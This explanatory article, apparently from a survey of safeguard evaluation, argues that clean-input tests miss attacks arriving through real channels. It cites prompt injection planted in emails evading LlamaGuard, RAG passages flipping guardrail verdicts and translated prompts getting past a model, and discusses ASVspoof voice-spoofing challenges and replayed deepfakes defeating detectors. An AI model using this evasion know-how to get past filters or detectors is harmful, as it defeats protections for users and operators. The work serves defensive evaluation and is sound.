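# Why safety tests run on clean inputs miss attacks that arrive through real deployment channels

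## Where an attack enters a system, and what a clean test assumes

AI developers use safeguards, which are the parts of a system meant to stop harmful use or manipulation. Examples include the training that makes a chat model refuse certain requests, a filter that screens incoming text, and a detector that distinguishes a live voice from a fake one. To test a safeguard, testers usually collect a set of attacks, feed them in and count how many get past. The way the attacks reach the safeguard during the test has a large effect on how well that count holds once the system is in use.

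*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested LlamaGuard, a language model made by Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe, on a large collection of public test data. LlamaGuard caught 97.4 per cent of plain harmful requests, the kind a user might type into a chat window, but only 27.4 per cent of attacks in which the instruction was planted inside an email, a piece of code or a table. Part of the gap arises because Meta trained LlamaGuard to recognise requests for harmful content, and a line such as "forward the latest invoice to this address" can be harmful only because of who wrote it and where it appears. Fomin works for a security vendor and was comparing LlamaGuard with a detector built for the study, which creates an interest in how the results are framed, but both figures are for LlamaGuard alone. A developer who knew only the higher figure would be badly prepared to put LlamaGuard in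 front of an email assistant.

### The route an input takes

In *SoK*, an early survey of machine learning security, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) described a system's attack surface as a pipeline. Sensors or data stores collect an input, software processes it, the model computes an output, and a person or machine acts on that output. In a self-driving car, the camera supplies a picture, the model classifies part of it as a stop sign, and the car brakes. Someone could interfere at any of these points, though usually a different person at each.

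A camera that admits staff to an office by their faces can be attacked at several stages. Anyone can stand in front of the lens and hold up anything. The sensor is hard to tamper with when it hangs on the owner's wall, but if the camera is in a customer's own phone, the customer controls it completely. Whoever runs the cable or network that carries the picture, or has broken into it, can interfere with transmission. The developer and the suppliers of the code control preprocessing, where software crops, resizes and compresses the picture, though an outsider who knows how the software resizes pictures can prepare one with that in mind. The safeguard (here a detector for masks and photographs) and the model that compares the face with the staff list are normally out of an outsider's reach, except through the data they learned from. The last stage is the action, unlocking the door, and someone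 who forces the door open bypasses all the earlier stages.

An email assistant has the same stages, but very different people can influence them. Its "sensor" is a mail server, and anyone with an email account can send it a message. Preprocessing strips the formatting, unpacks attachments and pastes the result into a longer prompt beside the user's request. This is how an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the assistant reads on someone's behalf, reaches the model.

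The input channel is the whole route by which data reaches the system, including the devices, networks, file formats and software that alter the data on the way. The entry point is the place on that route where the attacker inserts the attack. Voice biometrics distinguishes logical access, where fake speech arrives remotely as a signal, from physical access, where sound crosses a room to the system's microphone. A threat model describes what attackers want, know and control, and what resources they have. It should also include the entry point. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the British government's AI Security Institute, advises developers to state what each safeguard must prevent, which threat actors they have in mind and what they are assuming.

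A clean test feeds prepared inputs directly to the system, bypassing the channel they would pass through in use. Running a file of prompts through a filter is a clean test. Fomin's test with emails was also a clean test, strictly speaking, because the emails came from a dataset and didn't pass through a mail server.

Every clean test has a threat model, whether or not anybody wrote it down. Researchers who alter the pixels of a stored image to fool a classifier assume that the attacker can access the picture after the camera has taken it. They need to justify that assumption in each case. It can hold in bank fraud, where a fraudster who owns the phone with the camera can replace the picture but may have no access to the prediction, which the bank's server computes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore goes too far when it argues that an intruder with access to the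 pixels might as well change the prediction directly, and that research on such attacks is probably aimed at "a non-existent problem".

### Counting failures

Many detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which an input counts as an attack. A detector's accuracy depends on that threshold. At 0.5, Fomin's own detector caught 66.7 per cent of the planted instructions and raised false alarms on 6.8 per cent of harmless texts. At 0.9, it caught 53.1 per cent, with 3.7 per cent false alarms.

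Biometrics researchers often reduce this trade-off to one figure, the equal error rate (EER), where lower is better. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 fakes and 1,000 genuine (bona fide) samples. With a strict threshold, it misses 20 fakes and rejects 100 genuine samples. With a lax threshold, it misses 120 fakes and rejects 10 genuine samples. At a threshold in between, it misses 50 fakes and rejects 50 genuine samples, so the two error rates are equal and the EER is 5 per cent.

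The equal error rate (EER) is useful for ranking detectors but unreliable as a forecast of how they will perform in use. If one attempt in a thousand is an attack, a million attempts contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 genuine attempts. At its equal-error threshold, a detector with a 5% EER stops 950 of the attacks but also rejects 49,950 of the genuine attempts. Few operators would accept that many false rejections, so they set a different threshold. Testers also find the equal-error threshold from labelled test data, whereas a system in use keeps the threshold it already has. If a new microphone lowers the scores of real and fake voices by the same amount, the EER stays the same, but most of the fakes may now score below the old threshold and be accepted.

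For chat models and agents, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. The rate depends heavily on those conditions. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has an ASR of 1 per cent if the attacker gets one try, but about 98 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁹²) if the attacker gets 392 tries and any success counts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) takes the number 392 from a published comparison of two methods for getting a chat model to answer harmful requests. One method scored 89 per cent with 392 tries at each request, and the other scored 31 per cent with one try. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no trick added, to one of Meta's Llama 2 models 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies very random. For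 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success.

Somebody must also decide what counts as success, and that judge, often another language model, makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, exactly half of the attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the time on both. But the judge overcounts successful attacks on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured success rates are 60 and 46 per cent. Comparing a clean test with a test through the real channel carries the same risk if the judge is more accurate on one kind of output than the other.

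### What the test measures and what the attacker meets

Write F(a) = 1 if attack *a* succeeds against the system, and F(a) = 0 if it fails. A clean test has a fixed set of attacks, and it estimates

clean failure rate = average of F(a) over the attacks in the test set.

In use, an attacker at some entry point picks an attack from the set open to them there. The channel then turns *a* into T(a), and the system receives T(a). What the operator wants to know is

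deployment failure rate = average of F(T(a)) over the attacks that people make at that entry point.

An attacker who can see the results and try again will move towards whatever works best, so the average understates the risk and the worst case is a more accurate measure. Even without such an attacker, the two rates can differ for three reasons.

The channel may weaken the attack. For example, a pattern of tiny pixel changes that fools a classifier on a stored image may fail once the image is printed and photographed from ten metres away with a cheap, noisy camera. The attack then works on the clean input (F(a) = 1) but not on what the channel delivers (F(T(a)) = 0), so the clean test overstates the danger.

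The deployment channel may also remove the traces a safeguard relies on. Software that imitates a voice can leave faint irregularities in the signal, which a detector can learn to recognize. Playing the fake through a loudspeaker may blur those irregularities while leaving the voice convincing. If so, the detector can miss a fake in use that it caught in a clean test.

The entry point may also allow attacks that the test never contained. Studying T does not help in that case, because the problem is the test's list of attacks. Sometimes an attack is missing from the list because the safeguard's format cannot represent it. Fomin points out that two Meta filters, LlamaGuard and PromptGuard 2, cannot represent tool schemas, the machine-readable descriptions of the tools an AI agent can use. A tester therefore cannot give either filter an attack on an agent's tools in the form the agent would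 receive.

An invented example shows how the three effects combine. In a clean test, 10 of 100 attacks succeed. When the tester sends the same 100 through the channel, 4 of those 10 fail and 20 of the other 90 succeed, for a total of 26. Attackers at the real entry point, who can choose other attacks, succeed 40 times in 100. The channel therefore accounts for 16 points of the 30-point gap, and the choice of attacks accounts for the other 14. Testing through the channel exposes the 16 points, but only a longer list of attacks exposes the 14. The channel's two effects can also cancel out. If 8 attacks had stopped working and 8 others had started working, the success rate would have stayed at 10 per cent, and a tester who looked only at the total would have concluded that the channel made no difference.

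Adding retrieved documents to a prompt can make a safety filter miss some harmful queries it would otherwise catch, and catch others it would otherwise miss. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle*, studied filters in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common design in which software looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. They took 6,795 harmful queries, added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each, and had five language models serve as filters, judging each query with and without the passages. On average the verdict flipped in 10.9 per cent of cases, ranging from 3 to 24 per cent across the five models. In about 72 per cent of the flips, a harmful query that had been judged correctly now passed as safe. The rest corrected an earlier mistake. These flips occurred even though the added passages contained no attack.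 A developer can avoid this problem by putting the filter before the retrieval step, but the filter then never reads the documents.

Genuine inputs go through the channel too. Fomin's detector classified 99.2 per cent of ordinary emails from the Enron archive correctly when its training data had included other emails from the same archive. Without them it classified 82.6 per cent correctly, raising a false alarm on more than one harmless email in six. (The two figures come from different samples of the archive, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.) Ten years earlier, Papernot and colleagues had pointed out that a test score predicts performance only if the data in use come from the same distribution as the test data, and that most attacks work by breaking this assumption. They added that a model can score 100 per cent and still fail on inputs that almost never occur by chance, which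 are the inputs attackers look for.

### Why testers leave the channel out

Testers often have good reasons to use clean inputs, one of which is that a clean test can isolate a cause. She et al. held the query fixed and varied only the documents. They found that a single document caused most of the damage and that further ones added little. Swapping the relevant passages for random ones made three of the five input filters steadier and the other two less steady. Nobody could have isolated these effects from the logs of a live product, where everything changes at once.

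Clean tests are also easier to repeat. According to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a standard set of questions that stays the same over time makes it possible to compare models and years. The results of exercises with human attackers depend partly on the testers' expertise, their mood on the day and how well they get on with each other. In one study of biological attack planning, differences in participants' expertise affected the result more than access to a language model did.

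Clean tests also need little time or equipment. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports one that took about two hours on a single consumer computer. It put harmful requests to a small open model in English and in machine translation into five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers to the 75 English prompts and 35 to the 375 prompts in other languages. The exact rate is uncertain because a program did both the translating and the judging. Still, this clean test found a weakness that the English prompts had missed, which suggests that a better list of prompts may be enough for gaps of that kind.

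Finally, safety limits what evaluators can test. They should not release a pathogen to check whether a chatbot's advice was sound, and a trial attack on a live mail system may reach the mail of people who never agreed to take part. CSET acknowledges that evaluators instead measure proxies, such as whether a model gives accurate information, and that these are imperfect measures of the risk itself. The AI Security Institute accordingly lists tests on existing datasets as one kind of evidence among several, alongside attempts by human experts and automated tools to break the safeguards.

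### The cash machines

Computer security researchers learned about this problem from cash machines. In the early 1990s, customers of British banks complained of "phantom withdrawals", debits for cash they said they had never taken out. The banks replied that their systems could not be at fault, and many of the customers sued. Anderson (2015), in *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, recalled the case as 2,000 people against 13 banks, with £2 million in refunds at stake. Ross Anderson, then a research student at Cambridge, was the customers' expert witness, and he set out to learn how criminals actually robbed the machines.

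The cash machine designs were mathematically respectable. Typically, the bank encrypted the customer's account number under a secret key and took four digits of the result as the PIN. Anyone with that key could forge a card for any account, so manufacturers worked hard to protect the keys, the cipher and the messages between machine and bank.

Anderson (1993), in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, found from interviews with former bank staff and criminals, and from victims' statements, that thieves mostly bypassed the banks' cryptography. Two men in Winchester stood in queues, watched customers type their PINs, picked up discarded receipts printed with full account numbers, and copied the numbers onto blank cards. A bank clerk issued himself an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. In an American shopping mall, criminals installed a vending machine that accepted any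 bank card and PIN, dispensed cigarettes, and recorded the card details and PINs. Thieves also stole cards from the post, which by one estimate accounted for 30 per cent of all British payment card losses.

One large bank wrote the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number. A thief could change the account number on his own card to someone else's, and the machine would still accept his PIN, even though the cipher worked correctly.

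Anderson also listed the technical weaknesses that most worried the manufacturers, and found that only two of the cases on that list had led to losses. A later version for a wider readership, also called *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, reported that only two of hundreds of documented failures involved skilled technical attack. The main causes of phantom withdrawals were program bugs, stolen post and theft by bank staff.

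The evidence is limited because Anderson was working for one side of a lawsuit and could count only the frauds that had been discovered. A clever attack on the cipher might have left no trace except a customer whom the bank refused to believe. Strong encryption may also be one reason criminals turned to stealing mail. Neither point justifies the designers' threat model, which Anderson called "completely wrong". The designers had concentrated on what could happen rather than on the likely attacks that caused the losses.

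Gaikwad, who uses the episode as a precedent for AI testing, attributes the error to evaluators' mathematical training, which drew their attention to mathematical attacks. Anderson's own account is more specific. Companies had hired their cryptographers from government work, and these cryptographers brought the assumptions that attackers would have the skills of a signals intelligence agency and that each bank would have people able to assemble the components properly, which few banks did. Anderson therefore doubted that certifying security products one component at a time could work. He urged that certification also cover installation, training and maintenance, and test whether people of the expected skill could operate the equipment.

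## Speaker verification: separate tests for remote and on-site attacks

Speaker verification software uses a person's voice to check whether they are who they claim to be. Mobile phones, smart speakers and call centres use it. A customer first records a few sample sentences. When somebody later claims to be that customer, the software scores how similar the new voice is to the samples and accepts the speaker if the score is above a threshold.

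This works fairly well against people who speak in their own voices. Copies of the customer's voice are much harder to stop, because a good copy scores high for the same reason the customer does. A fraudster can make a copy in three common ways. Text-to-speech software reads out typed text in the customer's voice. Voice conversion changes a recording of someone else to sound like the customer. In a replay attack, the fraudster secretly records the customer and plays the recording back. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also lists human impersonation, but it usually takes professional skill and researchers have studied it least.

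Operators therefore add a second program, a spoofing detector, alongside the verifier. The detector scores how likely the sound is to be genuine, regardless of whose voice it is. A speaker has to pass both programs. *Optimizing Tandem Speaker Verification and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2022) lists four ways the pair can fail: the verifier rejects a real customer, the detector rejects a real customer, both accept another person speaking in their own voice, or both accept a fake.

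### From synthetic speech to two scenarios

After a conference session in 2013, researchers started ASVspoof, a series of public challenges for spoofing detectors (ASV stands for automatic speaker verification). The organisers publish labelled recordings, which participants use to build detectors. The organisers then release unlabelled recordings, participants return a score for each, and the organisers compare the scores with the withheld labels.

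The first challenge, in 2015, used text-to-speech and voice conversion, and the second, in 2017, used replay. Both ranked detectors by their equal error rate. The 2019 challenge was the first to include all three kinds of attack. The organisers split it into a logical access (LA) scenario, with synthetic and converted speech, and a physical access (PA) scenario, with replay. Each scenario had its own training data and ranking, and participants could not use data from one in the other.

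Two papers on ASVspoof 2019 describe logical access (LA) differently. *ASV spoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019), which documents the data, distinguishes LA from physical access (PA) by who controls the microphone. In LA, a remote user, such as a telephone banking customer, chooses the microphone. In PA, the system's designer controls it, as with a voice lock on a warehouse door. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which reports the results, describes LA by the attacker's route, in which the fraudster connects to the service and injects a synthetic voice into the line, bypassing the microphone.

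Both descriptions of LA fit a fraudster who feeds an audio file into a call, but only the first fits one who holds a loudspeaker to an ordinary telephone. The loudspeaker attack is remote and uses a microphone the bank does not control, but it does not bypass that microphone. The 2019 data followed the second, narrower description. The fakes went straight from the synthesis software into the test files, with no room, microphone or telephone line in between. Neither scenario included synthetic speech played through a loudspeaker.

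Wang and colleagues call direct injection the worst case because no room or microphone degrades the fake speech. That holds for the verifier, which receives the most convincing copy the attacker can make. But direct injection may be the easiest case for the detector, since any traces left by the synthesis software also arrive intact.

The PA data was simulated. Software took speech recorded in a nearly echo-free chamber and computed how it would sound in 27 environments, which combined three room sizes, three levels of echo and three distances from the microphone. For each environment, it simulated nine replay attacks, combining three distances at which the attacker might have recorded the victim with three qualities of loudspeaker. Simulation let the organisers vary one factor at a time and produce as much data as they wanted, but it also meant that no audio in the ranked PA test had travelled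 through a real room to reach the verifier.

### What a detector's mistakes cost

The organisers also changed the score in 2019. An equal error rate for the detector alone leaves out what the verifier would have done. If the detector lets through a fake that sounds nothing like the customer, the verifier will probably reject it and no harm follows. The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF), introduced in *t-DCF* (2018) and simplified in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020), puts a price on the mistakes of the two programs together. In the version the challenges adopted, the verifier is fixed and belongs to the organisers, and participants supply only the detector:

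cost = C₀ + C₁ × (share of genuine samples the detector rejects) + C₂ × (share of fakes the detector accepts).

The three coefficients depend on how common each kind of speaker is, the penalty for each mistake, and how often the verifier errs. The challenge's evaluation plan, *ASVspoof 2021* (Delgado, Evans and colleagues, 2021), assumes that 94.05 per cent of attempts come from real customers, 0.95 per cent from impostors using their own voices, and 5 per cent from fakes. The penalty is 1 unit for rejecting a customer and 10 for accepting an impostor or a fake. In an invented example, the verifier rejects 3 per cent of customers and accepts 3 per cent of ordinary impostors and 80 per cent of fakes.

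C₀ is the cost of the verifier's own mistakes on genuine speech. Rejected customers contribute 0.9405 × 1 × 0.03 and accepted impostors contribute 0.0095 × 10 × 0.03, for a total of 0.0311.

C₁ is the extra cost if the detector rejected all genuine speech. Turning away every customer would have a cost of 0.9405, but the verifier could no longer make the mistakes counted in C₀, so C₁ = 0.9405 − 0.0311 = 0.9094.

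C₂, the cost if the detector accepted every fake and only the verifier could reject them, is 0.05 × 10 × 0.80 = 0.40.

A detector that rejects 2 per cent of genuine samples and accepts 5 per cent of fakes then gives a cost of 0.0311 + 0.9094 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.0693. That number is hard to interpret by itself, so the organisers divide it by the cost of accepting every sample or the cost of rejecting every sample, whichever is lower. Here accepting every sample has the lower cost, 0.0311 + 0.40 = 0.4311, so the normalised score is 0.161. A score of 1 means that the operator would do as well with no detector.

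Even with a perfect detector, C₀ would remain, because the verifier would still mistake some speakers for others. The normalised score would then be 0.0311 ÷ 0.4311 = 0.072, the lowest any detector can achieve, which the organisers call the ASV floor. A score of 0.161 is therefore best read as 0.089 above the floor, and scores from tests with different floors are not directly comparable.

The floor can also make a weak attack look dangerous. If the verifier already rejects most of an attack's fakes, C₂ is small and C₀ makes up a large part of the total, which raises the floor. With the invented verifier, an attack that fools it only 5 per cent of the time has a floor of 0.55. In 2019 the best LA entry scored 0.44 against a voice-conversion attack labelled A17, more than six times its score over all attacks pooled, but a perfect detector would have scored 0.42. The next four entries scored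 between 0.78 and 0.88 against A17, so their detectors were failing to recognise it.

Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed shares and costs are arbitrary, and say they chose them partly to make good entries easier to tell apart. The choice matters a great deal. If fakes make up one attempt in a thousand and customers make up the difference, the cost is 0.052 with the example's detector and 0.041 without it, so at that threshold the bank would be better off switching the detector off. The organisers avoid the issue by scoring each entry at the threshold with the lowest cost on the test data, so the t-DCF, like the equal error rate, doesn't test a threshold set in advance.

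### Simulated rooms and real ones

By this measure, both 2019 scenarios looked nearly solved. The best LA entry scored 0.069 against a floor of 0.063, and the best PA entry scored 0.144 against a floor of 0.135. Very reverberant rooms made replay easier for the PA detectors to recognise, because a replayed voice picks up the room's echo twice, once when the attacker records it and again on playback. The same echo made the verifier less accurate, so the total cost rose in those rooms.

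The organisers had also hidden some real replay among the PA test files. They had collected 540 genuine and 2,160 replayed recordings from 26 speakers in three actual rooms, and they left these out of the ranking. Nautsch and colleagues reported the equal error rates side by side:

| Detector | Simulated replay | Real replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1st-placed entry | 0.39% | 30.74% |
| 2nd | 0.54% | 20.02% |
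| 3rd | 0.59% | 33.66% |
| 4th | 0.66% | 32.04% |
| 5th | 0.77% | 31.67% |
| Organisers' first baseline | 11.04% | 12.73% |
| Organisers' second baseline | 13.54% | 29.44% |

The first baseline, an older statistical model that every leading entry had beaten by a wide margin, did best on the real recordings. The winner's equal error rate rose from almost zero to more than half the 50 per cent that random guessing gives. Nautsch and colleagues think background noise is the most likely cause, because the simulation contained none and the two sets of results agreed better in the quieter rooms. They also suspect that the detectors had overfitted to the simulation. The real set was small and differed from the simulated one in several ways, so it can't show how much each cause contributed. But the first baseline's result shows that the real recordings contained evidence of replay that the higher-ranked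 detectors failed to use.

The missing noise also makes it hard to measure progress between challenges. Error rates for replay attacks fell sharply from the 2017 challenge to the 2019 one, but the 2017 recordings had background noise, and Nautsch and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to the change of data.

### Telephone lines and real rooms

For the 2021 challenge, the organisers included channel effects in the test data but not in the training data. Participants had to train on the 2019 recordings, which had never passed through a telephone network or a real room. They could use software to add noise, echo or compression to those recordings, but could not add other speech. Fifty-four teams entered the challenge, which had three tasks: LA, PA and a new one for deepfakes posted online.

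For the LA task, the organisers sent genuine speech and fakes from the same 13 attack algorithms as in 2019 through working telephone systems. Most conditions used internet calls, either within a local network or from France to Italy or Singapore. The calls used different codecs, the programs that compress speech for transmission, from older telephone standards to the modern Opus codec. In one condition, a mobile phone in Spain placed the calls over the public telephone network, where the organisers could neither control nor identify all the processing. Another condition had no coding or transmission, for comparison. Each condition contained the same mix of speakers and attacks, so the organisers could attribute differences in the results to the channel.

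The winning entry had an equal error rate of 1.3 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for the best baseline, and Liu and colleagues describe the top systems' performance as close to the best possible. The winner had passed its clean training recordings through transmission codecs, and the other top-five entries had altered theirs in other ways, for example by adding noise or echo. So although the supplied training data were clean, the best detectors had been trained on some rough imitation of a channel. Bandwidth mattered more than distance. Calls to Singapore were no harder for the detectors than calls within one building, but detectors did worse on codecs that discard the higher frequencies, which suggests that some of the traces they rely on lie there.

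The average hid a large effect on one attack. A18, a voice-conversion method, was hard to detect even without coding, with a median t-DCF of about 0.4 among the ten best systems. The median rose to about 0.7 over the GSM mobile codec and to more than 0.8 over the public telephone network, close to the score of a useless detector. Part of the rise may come from the verifier, because the t-DCF includes its mistakes and it may be less accurate on a poor line. A fraudster who could choose both the attack and the line would pick A18 over the telephone network, and a bank that read only the pooled result would not expect it.

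In the PA task, every system scored well above the floor of 0.12. The organisers made recordings in nine real rooms with three microphones and six talker positions, and replayed attackers' recordings in the same rooms. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the detectors being trained on simulated replay but tested on real replay. Attacks were harder to detect when the attacker had a better microphone, stood closer to the victim while recording, or used a better loudspeaker. The test was still not fully realistic, because the "live" talkers were themselves recordings played through a high-quality loudspeaker. The detectors therefore had to distinguish speech played through one loudspeaker from speech recorded off that loudspeaker and played through another. It is not known whether a human mouth would be easier or harder to distinguish from a loudspeaker.

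The organisers also repeated their 2019 comparison in reverse. They measured the echo and background noise of the real rooms, used the measurements to simulate a new set of genuine and replayed speech, and hid it among the test files. Detectors trained on simulated replay did worse on this set than on real replay, and four of the ten best scored above 0.99, which meant they were useless. The simulation apparently lacked traces that real recording and playback leave behind. Simulated replay had made the leading detectors look far too good in 2019, but in 2021 it made them look worse than they were in real rooms, so an operator could not have corrected for the error by assuming that simulated attacks are always easier to detect.

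### Deepfakes and unfamiliar genuine voices

The deepfake task had no verifier because the attacker wants to fool a human listener. The organisers compressed real and fake speech with common media formats such as MP3 and scored the detectors by equal error rate. As in the other tasks, participants could first submit scores repeatedly and see their results on a small part of the data, the progress set. They then made one final submission, which the organisers scored on the larger evaluation set.

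On the progress set, 23 of 33 systems had an equal error rate under 10 per cent, and the best was under 1 per cent. On the evaluation set, every system exceeded 15 per cent. The evaluation set differed mainly in including speech from two other collections, made for voice-conversion competitions in 2018 and 2020, which added many new attack algorithms. It also included some compression formats that the progress set lacked, but compression had only a modest effect.

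The winning system's errors came mainly from scoring genuine speech as suspicious when the speakers and recording set-ups were new to it, rather than from missing new kinds of fake. Liu and colleagues found this by recombining the data. With genuine speech from the familiar 2019 source, the system's error rate was 0.33 per cent against the familiar fakes and 0.60 per cent against the new ones. With genuine speech from the 2018 collection, its error rate against all the fakes was 23.4 per cent. An operator using such a system would turn away honest customers, much as Fomin's text detector raised false alarms on ordinary emails from an unfamiliar archive.

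### Silence as a clue

Some detectors relied on the quiet parts of a recording. Earlier studies had suggested this, and the 2021 challenge organisers tested it with further subsets of recordings. They used software to remove pauses and silences from some recordings, added these to the test files without telling participants, and compared the results with those for unaltered recordings.

The 2019 source recordings have long silences at the beginning and end. Voice conversion starts from a real recording and preserves these silences, but text-to-speech software does not produce them. A detector trained on this material can score well by treating a long silence as a sign of a real person, a rule that a fraudster can defeat by adding silence with any audio editor. Without the silences, the ten best LA systems did substantially worse, especially against text-to-speech.

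Liu and colleagues then tested how well silence alone could identify fakes, using only the proportion of each recording that contained no speech. With genuine speech from the 2019 source and fakes from all the sources, this measure had an equal error rate of 10.4 per cent. When the genuine speech came from the 2020 collection instead, the rate was 51.1 per cent, no better than chance. The measure also separated two sets of genuine recordings, from 2019 and 2018, with an error rate of 11.9 per cent. This may explain why the deepfake detectors rejected unfamiliar genuine speech. They had probably learned, at least in part, to recognise genuine speech by the way speakers paused in the training data.

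The evidence is less clear for replay. Playing back a recording doesn't change the length of its silences, yet the PA detectors also did worse after the organisers cut the silences. Pauses contain the hum and echo of a room, which may be a legitimate sign of replay. The software also removed very short stretches of speech, so some of the decline in all three tasks may come from damage to the recordings. Whatever the cause, participants could not have noticed the problem from their ordinary scores, because the familiar test data contained the same silences as the training data.

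### ASVspoof 5

The fifth challenge, in 2024, merged LA and deepfake detection. *ASVspoof 5*, by Wang, Delgado and colleagues, describes two tracks. In Track 1, participants built only a detector, for uses such as checking recordings on social media. In Track 2, they defended a whole verification system against fakes injected into a telephone line, and could redesign the verifier as well as the detector.

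The organisers addressed several weaknesses of the earlier data. They used recordings from almost 2,000 speakers, each with their own equipment and surroundings, instead of about 100 in a studio. They trimmed the silence from both ends of every evaluation recording. The people who supplied the attacks tuned them against stand-in detectors as well as a stand-in verifier, whereas in earlier challenges the organisers had checked only that fakes fooled a verifier. Seven of the 16 attacks in the evaluation were adversarial, meaning a specially built filter had altered the sound to mislead the software. The Malafide filter targets the detector, and the Malacopula filter targets the verifier. The attackers never had access to the participants' own detectors and finalised their attacks beforehand, so the results provide little evidence of how the detectors would perform against a fraudster who can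 keep trying against the real system.

The two baseline detectors, which had performed well on earlier ASVspoof data, had equal error rates of 29 and 36 per cent in Track 1. Under the closed condition, which restricted participants to the supplied training data, the best participant reached 8.6 per cent. Under the open condition, which also allowed models pre-trained on large amounts of other speech, the best reached 2.6 per cent. The team that won the open condition had an error rate of 14.3 per cent in the closed one. Other changes to its system may explain some of the improvement, but other teams that entered both conditions also did better in the open one, which suggests that the broader training data helped.

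In Track 2 the organisers scored only each system's final decision to accept or reject, using a cost function similar to the t-DCF. Their own verifier without a working detector scored 0.69. The best closed entry scored 0.28 and the best open entry 0.08.

The fuller analysis, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), covers 53 teams and reports that detectors still did worse on adversarial attacks and on speech that had passed through neural codecs, which compress speech and then rebuild it with a neural network. Genuine speech rebuilt this way may carry traces like those of a fake, so detectors could have trouble telling the two apart if telephone and messaging services adopt such codecs.

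The 2024 organisers also tested something that the equal error rate and the t-DCF had both left out, whether a detector works at a threshold chosen in advance. For Track 1 they used the cost

1.9 × (share of genuine samples rejected) + (share of fakes accepted),

and calculated it twice, once at the best threshold for the test data and once at a threshold fixed beforehand. The winner of the open condition had a cost of 0.075 at the best threshold and 1.0 at the fixed one, where it accepted every fake. The cause was simple. The fixed threshold, about −0.64, assumes that scores are log-likelihood ratios, which are negative when the evidence favours a fake. Many teams had scaled their scores to lie between 0 and 1, so every recording passed. The organisers had encouraged log-likelihood ratios without requiring them, and rescaling the scores can usually fix the problem. The third-placed open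 entry, whose scores were better calibrated, had costs of 0.094 and 0.138. An operator choosing between the two on the headline ranking would need to recalibrate the winner before switching it on.

There has been no sixth ASVspoof challenge so far. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (June 2026) still refers to ASVspoof 5 as the latest. The *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025) announced a separate competition that also covers spoofing-resistant speaker verification, with results scheduled for December 2025. ASVspoof 5 did not include the physical access task, on which every detector fell well short in 2021. Liu and colleagues found few later studies that used the 2021 replay recordings.

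## Synthetic speech played through a loudspeaker: an attack between two test tracks

A fraudster who has cloned a customer's voice can play the clone through a loudspeaker into a door microphone or an ordinary telephone. ASVspoof 2019 did not cover this attack, because it tested synthetic speech only as files and replay only with recordings of real people. Nautsch and colleagues recognised the gap when they reported the results, and suggested that later challenges include "blended attacks", such as replaying synthetic speech to an on-site microphone or replaying a real person's voice to a remote service. According to *EchoFake* (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025), the ASVspoof 2021 physical access task had no replayed synthetic speech either.

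In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) tested replayed synthetic speech on detectors that judge only whether speech is real or synthetic. They did not include a speaker verifier.

### The ReplayDF recordings

Their dataset, ReplayDF, takes genuine speech from one public collection and fake speech from another. The fakes came from four text-to-speech models (Bark, VITS and two versions of XTTS) in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Spanish. For each combination of language and model, the researchers chose ten fake clips and ten genuine ones, which made 480 clips. They played all 480 through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a microphone, and repeated this for 109 pairs of loudspeaker and microphone. This produced 52,320 recordings, totaling 132.5 hours.

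Müller and colleagues played the genuine clips through the loudspeaker as well as the synthetic ones, so a detector could not score well on ReplayDF just by recognising the sound of a loudspeaker. They also kept the original files, which let them score each detector on the same clips before and after replay.

### Missed fakes

All six publicly available detectors did worse on the replayed clips. The best of them, W2V2-AASIST, combines a model pre-trained on large amounts of speech with a classifier that detects traces of synthesis. Its equal error rate rose from 10.6 to 24.8 per cent. Müller and colleagues then retrained W2V2-AASIST on five different datasets. The error rate of the best version, trained on the Open Dataset of Synthetic Speech, rose from 4.7 to 18.2 per cent, and that of the version trained on ASVspoof 5 rose from 12.5 to 34.8 per cent.

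For the best version they also reported the share of clips it classified correctly at a fixed threshold. The last column gives its results after further training with room acoustics:

| Source of the speech | Original files | Replayed | Replayed, after room-acoustics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 82.6% | 40.7% | 56.9% |
| VITS | 82.2% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| XTTS v1.1 | 100.0% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
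| XTTS v2 | 100.0% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| Genuine speech | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

On average, the detector caught 91 per cent of fakes as files and 55 per cent after they were replayed through a loudspeaker, while its accuracy on genuine speech barely changed. An operator might not notice the drop, because false alarms would stay rare and few honest users would complain.

At this threshold, the detector missed 45 per cent of the replayed fakes, a worse failure than the equal error rate suggests. An operator could catch more of them with a stricter threshold, but if it were set where the two error rates are equal, the detector would also reject nearly one genuine clip in five.

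Müller and colleagues found that other detectors made the opposite error, tending to label all the replayed clips fake, including the genuine ones. These detectors were trained on some older datasets, including ASVspoof 2019, in which the fakes and the genuine recordings contain different kinds of noise, so they may have learned to treat poor sound as a sign of a fake. Replay can therefore cause missed fakes or false alarms, depending on the training data.

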